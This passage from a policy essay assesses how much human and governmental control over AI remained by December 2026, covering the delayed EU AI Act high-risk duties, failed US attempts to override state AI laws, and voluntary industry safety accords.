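The EU's AI Act was supposed to require makers of "high-risk" AI systems to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight from August 2026. These systems include those that screen job applicants, mark exams or assess people for credit. Similar duties for AI built into products such as medical devices were to follow in August 2027. The EU postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, under changes that the European Commission proposed in November 2025.

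The delay has at least three plausible causes. The technical standards for compliance were late, and several countries had not chosen authorities to enforce the rules. Companies had lobbied for more time. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. European governments were also worried about falling behind the United States and China, while the US government was pressing them to relax their technology rules.

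Entrenchment explains only part of this. The missing standards were a practical problem that would have existed even without lobbying, and the fear of falling behind reflects the rivalry that Collingridge described. The EU also kept the Act's bans on certain uses and its duties for developers of general-purpose models.

But the delay will probably add to entrenchment. The Act exempts most high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers significantly change the design. A recruitment program sold during the extra 16 months can therefore stay outside the rules as long as its design stays much the same. This gives suppliers a reason to sell early and then change as little as possible, which partly undoes the advantage of having passed a law before the products spread.

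### The attempts to override American states

In the United States, the industry's supporters have tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban, which governors and attorneys general from both parties had opposed, along with child-safety groups. Supporters tried again that autumn in the annual defence bill and failed.

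President Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025. It directed the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome. Only Congress or the courts, not a president, can override a state law. The order also called for a national law that would replace state rules but leave state protections for children in place.

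The states continued to regulate AI. New York's governor signed Bores's bill later that month, and California's laws on chatbots and on transparency by frontier developers took effect in January 2026. Congress could still override these state laws.

If the industry had been as strong as Callander fears, it would have easily won a ban on state laws, which the president and the party that controlled Congress supported. The ban failed partly because harm to children became public while the bill and the order were under discussion, and because states defend their powers whatever the subject. The industry did better at the easier task of preventing a strict national law.

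### How much control remained in December 2026

Several of these changes are difficult to price, but the time that each took and the people who bore the cost can be compared.

| Change | Who resisted | Time | Main cost | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Paying users | 6 months | Running the old model, redesigning its successors | Entrenchment, for the delay |
| Replace Claude at the Pentagon | Military users, contractors, Anthropic | About 7 months | Retraining, security reviews, new connections | Dispute over safeguards |
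| Suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Security experts, universities | Almost immediate, lasting several weeks | Lost access for customers and defenders | New information |
| Restrict local data centres | Developers | One election | Lost investment and taxes | Local bills, water and pollution |
| Postpone the EU's high-risk duties | Supporters of the Act | 12 to 16 months of delay | More systems outside the rules | Late standards, lobbying and rivalry |
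| Override state AI laws | States, senators of both parties | No ban after two attempts in Congress in 2025 | Political effort, lawsuits | Politics |

Individual AI products were still easy to control, far more so than Collingridge's reactors. A developer could switch off a model on its own servers in hours, and even a reluctant military could replace one in months. Models with published weights, such as GLM-5.3, were the exception because nobody could recall them. Switching off or replacing one model also did not reduce people's dependence on chatbots in general.

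Control over the industry was weaker, but it had not disappeared. State legislatures could pass laws, voters could refuse data centres, and campaign money had not won the elections. What the United States lacked was a national law that set duties for AI companies. In its place it had the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI.)

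On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The accord at least gives outsiders a way to find faults, much like the process regulation that Casper and colleagues recommend. But it is voluntary, so a company can leave, and may do so when an audit becomes expensive or embarrassing.

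Control over the pace of frontier development was weakest of all. The June order showed that the US government could use powers meant for exports to cut off access to a finished model, but no American law limited how quickly a company could train the next one. Amodei's proposed waiting period had not been adopted. The only slowdown in force was one Anthropic had imposed on itself, which forecasters expected to delay dangerous capabilities by days.

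The government tried to use its power as a customer on one developer, Anthropic, and the result was discouraging for anyone who hopes to set the pace that way. The Pentagon ended a contract worth up to $200 million and barred its contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Anthropic kept its two prohibitions, and nine months later investors valued the company at $1.75 trillion.
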